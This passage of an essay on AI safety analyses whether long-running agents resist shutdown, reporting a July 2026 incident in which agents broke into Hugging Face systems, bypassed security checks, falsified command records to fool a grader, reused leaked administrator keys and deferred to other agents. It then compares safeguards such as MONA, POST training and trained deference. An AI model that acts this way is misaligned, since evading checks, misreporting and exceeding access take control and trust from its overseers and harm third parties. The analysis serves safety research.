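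Another large stop is weaker evidence about resistance, because agents that end without warning have no chance to resist. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents on the board ended at the same time, including the eleven that GPT-5.6 Sol had picked out as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, but don't know why.

Wijk and colleagues ran twelve searches across the transcripts, but none looked specifically for attempts to avoid shutdown. Searches for related behaviour found agents evading automated security checks, often when a check blocked their next step. Agents evaded people much less often. In the example closest to preventing a correction, an agent considered keeping a method off the board for a while, partly to avoid a fix that would have closed the gap it was using.

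Some agents also falsified the record of their own commands, in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. The cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests meant to deceive the automatic grader, but the false entries appeared in the transcripts the investigators were reading. A technique an agent develops to get a better score could also hide its behaviour from the people who decide whether to stop it.

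The independent investigation covered events only up to 13 July, so it didn't examine the shutdown. OpenAI's own report is the main evidence that the agents didn't resist the shutdown.

### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some of the agents on the board behaved as if they cared about more than their own task, contrary to the first premise of the short-horizon argument. They tried experiments that could ruin their own task in order to learn something useful to others. An agent might disable the program it was supposed to attack, knowing that it couldn't restore the original, to see whether a weaker copy would replace it. Others set up scripts to report on the grader after they had submitted their answer and stopped running. One agent reasoned that it would never see the result but that helping would be altruistic.

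An agent's willingness to end its own run for the group counts against the idea that these agents had a survival instinct. But it also creates a problem for operators, because stopping one agent doesn't stop a project that others will continue. The agent that started the main board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget for it, and the newcomer went on to coordinate hundreds of agents. The board worked as a persistent, shared memory, and deleting one agent's notes would have left most of it intact.

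On 19 July, agents built on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left in the shared service and used them to regain administrator access to the service.

The sacrifices should be interpreted cautiously because many of the volunteers gave up very little. They had little budget left, or believed they would fail anyway because their transcript already contained the flag. Even an agent that values its remaining hours of work would lose little by volunteering when few remain. Agents with more to lose were less willing. The agent that first proposed the reporting scripts deleted its own script minutes before submitting, because it thought the risk to its task outweighed the likely benefit. Another promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours.

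OpenAI had also trained the model to work with other agents, so helping them may have been a habit that training rewarded, with no lasting concern for what happened after the run. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often joined whatever work was under way without much thought about whether it would help their own task, which fits a habit at least as well as a long-term goal. The researchers also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and they noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. This may have made the agents look more public-spirited than they were.

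### Failures to follow instructions

All of this could be agents failing to follow instructions, made worse by training that rewarded the wrong things. In the NanoGPT case, the instructions conflicted. In ExploitGym, agents had impossible tasks and no good way to give up. OpenAI also found that agents had been rewarded for similar behaviour in training. One agent, told to recreate a software library without seeing the original, broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and got a high score. OpenAI's later review found that such cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model.

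An experiment after the attack supports this reading. OpenAI measured how often models compromised systems outside their task during ExploitGym. In preliminary results, the rate could fall by more than 99% when the models ran with the software and standing instructions of OpenAI's public coding agent. Those instructions encourage the agent to stay within bounds. If changing the software and instructions makes so much difference, the behaviour probably doesn't come from a fixed goal that the model pursues in every setting.

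The ExploitGym instructions specified which weakness to use and included a warning that other approaches would fail. The agents weren't simply confused about this rule, since they discussed it at length while looking for ways around it. Better instructions may reduce such behaviour by making the rule matter more, even to an agent that already understood it.

### Early signs of resistance

These cases can also be read as early signs of resistance, because the agents kept pushing towards an outcome when something blocked them. Soares warned about this kind of persistence. On this view, a scanner that blocks a command and an engineer who says "stop" are both obstacles to the agent's result, and an agent that has learned to get past the scanner may need to generalise only slightly to try the same with the engineer.

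The agents regained access after losing it, falsified their own records and created administrator accounts. They did this to get a score, but any of the same abilities could help an agent defeat a correction. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot".

An agent that gets around software restrictions may still obey a person who tells it to stop. Software often blocks agents for reasons unrelated to what anyone wants, such as a missing file or a bad setting, and developers reward agents for finding a way around. An order to stop is direct evidence of what the operator wants, and an agent can treat it differently. GPT-5.6 Sol seems to do so. It was one of the two models in the attack, but it almost always complied when Biyani and colleagues inserted stop requests into recorded work, though those tests were far shorter and the circumstances were different.

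The agents also stopped for one another. They developed their own conventions for holding and vetoing actions, and one dropped a plan to email the owner of a private dataset after another agent objected. They didn't always listen, and one complained on the board that others had ignored its requests to pause. Still, persistent agents could change course mid-task when they deferred to the source of a message. Their deference to other agents should worry operators, because those agents had no authority over them. In one case, an agent paused because it recognised that its next action was unauthorised. Another agent then gave it a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

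### What longer runs add

OpenAI found that agents that could work for longer were more likely to probe their sandbox and join the board. That could happen even if their goals stayed the same. Suppose an agent never plans more than an hour ahead but keeps trying to get past a barrier, with a 1% chance of success each hour. It will succeed in 1% of one-hour runs and in about half of 72-hour runs (1 − 0.99⁷² ≈ 0.515), because the longer runs give it more attempts.

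OpenAI's comparison with earlier models matters because an agent that stops at the first barrier gains nothing from extra time. Run length and persistence each increase the effect of the other, and companies that sell agents for long jobs want both.

The grader is the other reason a short planning horizon is less reassuring than it seems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly trying to get a high score by the end of the episode, which is the goal Shah expects this kind of training to produce. That goal was enough to lead them to spend days breaking into another company's systems.

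A fairly simple experiment could show how close such evasion is to resistance. Researchers could replay the recorded runs in which agents evaded a restriction, starting each from the moment the barrier appeared. In some replays, the agent would meet only the barrier. In others, it would also receive a verified message from its operator telling it to stop. If agents that work around the barrier nearly always obey the message, the main problem is how they treat rules and software. If they also try to get around the message, the same persistence is already producing resistance to correction.

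## Safeguards that do and do not depend on a short horizon

On long jobs, developers can try to keep the agent concerned only with the near term, by dividing the work into stages, discounting later rewards or training on immediate approval. This stops working if the agent comes to care about the whole job anyway. Developers can instead try to build an agent that accepts correction however far ahead it looks, by making it indifferent to how long it runs or by training it to defer to people.

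### Stages with a human check between them

Suppose the company splits the 72-hour migration into nine eight-hour stages, and each stage starts only after an engineer approves the previous one. In the first worked example, an agent with eight hours of work left did better by complying with a halt, while one with 40 hours left did better by resisting. An agent that cared only about its current stage, and valued each hour of it separately, would therefore always comply.

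The checks also help with a far-sighted agent, because the job now ends unless someone renews it. The agent can't continue by ignoring a message to stop, as long as software outside its control enforces the end of each stage.

But a far-sighted agent has a reason to influence the check. After the first stage, approval is worth 64 more hours of work to it. If leaving an error out of its report raises the chance of approval from 80% to 95%, it gains an expected 0.15 × 64 = 9.6 hours. An agent that cares only about the stage it has just finished gains nothing from this. If the company isn't sure which kind of agent it has, the engineer needs to inspect the database and not just the agent's report.

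### Discounting later rewards

Developers could also make agents impatient by discounting later rewards in training. Thornley considers this promising, but developers rarely do it at present. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all software for training language models sets the discount factor to 1, so a reward counts the same whenever it arrives.

A long job limits how steeply an agent can discount future rewards. If the migration takes 2,000 commands and the only reward comes at the end, a discount factor of 0.99 per command makes that reward worth about two billionths of its full value when the agent starts. Keeping half the value requires a factor of about 0.99965. With that factor, all the agent's future commands together count as much as about 2,900 immediate ones, which is more than the whole job, so the agent is no longer short-sighted in any useful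 sense.

Discounting also has a side effect that *ProCredit* (2026) calls a "length tax". Even a turn that changes nothing delays all later rewards and so lowers their value. In the paper's experiments, discounting shortened agents' runs on tasks at all three levels of difficulty. Shorter runs give an agent less time to cause problems, but asking the engineer a question also takes a turn. Unless developers exempt such turns, discounting teaches the agent to avoid the pauses in which people could correct it. Discounting also does little to stop an agent that values the finished job from resisting correction, since even an impatient one resists when the job is nearly done.

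### Rewarding approval instead of results

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes a way to train agents for long tasks without rewarding them for later results, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The paper's senior author, Rohin Shah, expects training to produce agents that care only about the episode.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action at step *i* that gives the highest expected value of

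*r*(*i*) + *γr*(*i*+1) + *γ*²*r*(*i*+2) + …,

where *r*(*i*) is the reward at that step and *γ* is the discount factor. MONA replaces all the later rewards with a single number from an overseer:

*r*(*i*) + *A*(*i*).

The approval, *A*(*i*), is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the job. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing the action's results.

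Under MONA, the migration agent could still learn to back up the old database on Monday, because an overseer would approve of that. Suppose the agent also saved a password on Monday that let it regain access after an engineer removed the agent on Wednesday. Ordinary training could reinforce saving the password once the agent was rewarded for finishing the migration. MONA would reinforce saving it only if the overseer had approved on Monday.

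Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state and the current reward. That reward includes the overseer's approval, so the agent may still gain by misleading the overseer about what it is doing now.

The MONA experiments tested for cheating that takes at least two steps, none of which would work alone. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests and then for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. MONA kept the same rewards, but the reward for the code no longer influenced how the model wrote its tests. The model earned less measured reward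 than with ordinary training but wrote better code.

In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only its own summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality made little difference to its performance.

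The third experiment most closely resembled interference with oversight. An agent in a simple grid had to push a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected the box going in. An agent trained to look far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box so it could score twice. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

These results show that the method can remove an incentive to prepare for later cheating. But nobody tried to stop the agents, and the episodes with language models had only two steps, so the results don't show how the agents would respond to a halt.

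MONA also reduces performance, because the agent can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose cheating they think developers can still detect and correct. MONA also doesn't stop cheating that takes only one step, so they advise making each step small enough that people can evaluate it accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable harm within it. In the migration, where one command can delete a table, an eight-hour stage would be far too large a step.

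### How a chain of stages becomes one long job

Giving each stage to a separate agent doesn't necessarily keep the horizon short. Farquhar and colleagues ran another version of the loan experiment in which a second model, with fixed weights, made the decisions. They rewarded the first model with approval based on the decision that followed from its summary, so it still learned to signal nationality even though it had no later step of its own to prepare for.

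The same could happen in the migration. If developers trained on its recorded stages and scored each one by whether the whole migration succeeded, the training episode would effectively be the whole job, however many agents shared it. Training would then favour actions on Monday that made success on Thursday more likely, including those that made the job harder to halt on Tuesday.

Approval can depend on results to different degrees. In the safest version that Farquhar and colleagues describe, overseers ask whether an action would help them finish the job themselves. In a less restrictive version, overseers predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues the job. In the least restrictive version, they let the job run to its end and score the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) addresses the open problem of how the protection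 weakens as approval depends more on results.

Developers will be tempted to base training more on results. In the grid experiment, optimising over more steps tended to improve performance, but it also made the agent more likely to block the camera. Even if training doesn't link the stages of a task, notes can, for example when the agent reads an instruction in every session not to let the job be cancelled.

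### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, suggests training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), which leaves them free to plan far ahead. A trajectory's length is the number of steps before shutdown. An agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose each.

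Suppose one run of the migration ends on Tuesday with 30 tables copied, and another ends on Thursday with 60. A POST agent has no preference between them, and would still have none if the Thursday run copied 100 tables or only ten. But if two runs both end on Tuesday, it always chooses the one with more tables copied. These preferences violate Completeness, one of the conditions of the theorem about patient agents. People can have similar gaps in their preferences. Someone who can't decide between pistachio and mint ice cream may still be undecided after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint.

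In practice, an agent can't choose exactly when it will be shut down, but it can make shutdown at a given time more or less likely. Thornley's example is an agent that makes paperclips and can either allow a shutdown or give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if shutdown comes at step 2 | 1 (90% likely) | 0 (10% likely) |
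| Paperclips if shutdown comes at step 3 | 3 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) |
| Expected total | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the expected total number of paperclips resists shutdown. A POST agent compares the options one row at a time. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip in each row, and it doesn't care which row it ends up in, so it allows shutdown. If staying on for the extra step produced a million paperclips instead of two, allowing shutdown would still be better by one paperclip in each row. The safeguard therefore doesn't depend on how much the agent could achieve later.

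The argument also assumes that an agent with no preference among several outcomes won't give anything up to change their odds. Thornley compares such an agent to a customer who likes every flavour on an ice-cream shop's prize wheel equally and so has no reason to bribe the shop to bias the wheel.

A POST agent can still make long-term investments. Suppose it can earn its user $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 later. Taking the dollar is better if shutdown comes early, but investing is better if it comes late. Thornley shows that, under some extra conditions, the agent adds up each option's value across the possible shutdown times and ignores how its choice affects their probabilities. If a dollar counts equally in both cases, the totals are 1 + 1 = 2 for taking the dollar and 0 + 3 = 3 for investing, so it invests. Thornley compares the agent to a person who is certain that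 they cannot change their chance of dying at any moment. Such a person would still save money, just as a POST agent could still spend Monday on backups.

### Training and results

Developers train an agent this way with a method called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). They put the agent in the same situation repeatedly and lower its reward when it keeps choosing runs of the same length. They also keep it from observing or remembering the lengths it chose before, so its best strategy is to choose among the lengths at random and do as well as it can within each one.

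*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley et al., 2025) first tested it on simple agents that collect coins in a grid, and the agents learned both parts of the strategy. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen et al., 2026) extended the work to more capable grid agents and to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

They score an agent on two measures. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that it collects, given the length of the run it ended up with. Neutrality measures how evenly it spreads its choices over the possible lengths. If *p* is the probability of each length, neutrality is

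−Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

With two possible lengths, an even split scores 1 for neutrality and a 90–10 split scores about 0.47. The grid agents were 11% or 18% more useful than conventionally trained ones, depending on the training algorithm. The language model described in the paper's abstract had maximum usefulness and near-maximum neutrality.

In a more relevant test, the language models could pay to influence when shutdown happened, a kind of choice that wasn't in their training. Cullen and colleagues report that training cut the average probability of paying from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. The share of prompts on which paying was the most likely choice fell from more than half to 1% or less.

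This is a large improvement, but in theory a POST agent should never pay. An agent that paid 30% of the time would have a 97% chance of paying at least once in ten independent opportunities, and a run of several days could offer many opportunities. Always taking the model's most likely choice would nearly eliminate the problem on these prompts, but each prompt involved a single decision rather than a long job.

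### Objections to the proposal

Thorstad argues that the proposal reduces performance too much. In his example, a game lasts two steps, but the agent can press a button to add three more, which gives it time to collect both available coins. A conventional agent presses the button, while a fully neutral agent presses it only about half the time, however many more coins the longer game offers. Both agents get the maximum score for usefulness, because the score is based only on what an agent achieves in the time it has. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the ordinary meaning of "usefulness".

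For the migration, this drawback seems acceptable as long as people decide how long the job should last. The agent might not request an extra day that it needed, but the engineer could still grant one.

Thornley accepts that these agents can be reckless. Suppose an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it isn't shut down afterwards. The chance of early shutdown is 1% if it works honestly and 99% if it steals. Honest work earns $100 on average and theft earns $3, but theft earns a dollar more for any given run length, so the agent steals. Thornley replies that people can then shut it down and retrain it to avoid theft. That works for mistakes people can survive and repair, but is less reassuring if the agent deletes the only copy of a company's records, especially since the threat of shutdown no longer deters it.

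Neutrality also requires that resistance put the agent at some disadvantage. If the agent lost nothing by ignoring a halt message, it might sometimes ignore it. Thornley thinks resistance almost always uses time or computing power that the agent could have put toward its goal, and that people can add further disadvantages. An agent could also block a shutdown by accident, for example by building a factory on top of the button, so people should have several independent ways to stop it.

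Thornley expects copies of a neutral agent to be neutral too, and thinks that creating a non-neutral agent would take a conspicuous training process. But an agent with internet access might instead use another company's model, which nobody has trained to be neutral.

The proposal is also narrower than corrigibility. A POST agent can still avoid other kinds of incapacitation. A robot, for example, will wait for cars to pass before crossing a road. Likewise, the migration agent has a reason to resist losing a permission, since without it the agent would copy fewer tables in a run of any given length. To change its permissions safely, the engineer should shut it down first and restart it afterwards.

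### Training agents to defer

The more familiar approach is to train agents to follow authorised people's instructions, including instructions to stop. Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describe how each company wants its models to behave. A written rule about stopping or staying within the scope of a job protects people only if the model follows it in situations the company didn't anticipate.

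Thornley gives three reasons why training might not make agents deferential. Developers can't penalise interference that they fail to notice. An agent may learn to avoid only the methods they penalised, and find others later. And an agent that already has a goal worth protecting may pretend to be deferential during training to avoid being changed. Deference is also complicated to learn, because whether a result is acceptable depends on how the agent brings it about. For example, an agent resists if it avoids shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it avoids shutdown by doing good work.

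An aversion to every method of resisting correction can still be too weak to restrain an agent with days of work left, as in the first worked example, unless the agent treats deference as an unbreakable rule.

Thorstad is more optimistic that deference will generalise. He gives the example of his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but prefers to drop it once told to. An agent could likewise want to finish its job but still want to stop when asked. Thorstad also argues that today's models learn general features of situations, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. By the same reasoning, a model could recognise an unfamiliar request to stop.

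Biyani and colleagues' results support him to some extent. When they inserted stop requests into recorded work, most models almost always complied if they could check the sender. But some models complied much less often when they couldn't, and none of those tasks is known to have lasted for days. Even imperfect deference would help a POST agent, because a neutral agent needs only a slight reason not to resist, and disliking resistance provides one. Monitoring of whole runs, which OpenAI added after its July 2026 pause, can supplement any of these safeguards.

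### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Premise it protects | Cost in usefulness | Evidence on multi-day tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages with human checks | The agent's concern ends with its task, and its tasks stay short | Waiting for reviewers | None on resistance. Sumner's 11-day port of Bun shows only that frequent checks are practical |
| Discounted reward | Over a short span, resisting gains less than it costs | Agents neglect distant results and may avoid useful pauses | None |
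| MONA | The agent's concern ends with its task or episode | Agents miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand | None. The language-model tests had two steps |
| Preferences only between same-length trajectories | None. It should work at any planning horizon, provided resistance costs something | Agents won't pay to extend a run and may risk early shutdown | None. Tests used grid games and single choices by small language models |
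| Trained deference | Resisting has an immediate cost. An unbreakable rule would need none of the premises | Agents may obey stop requests from people with no authority | None. Stop requests in recorded runs covered shorter tasks |
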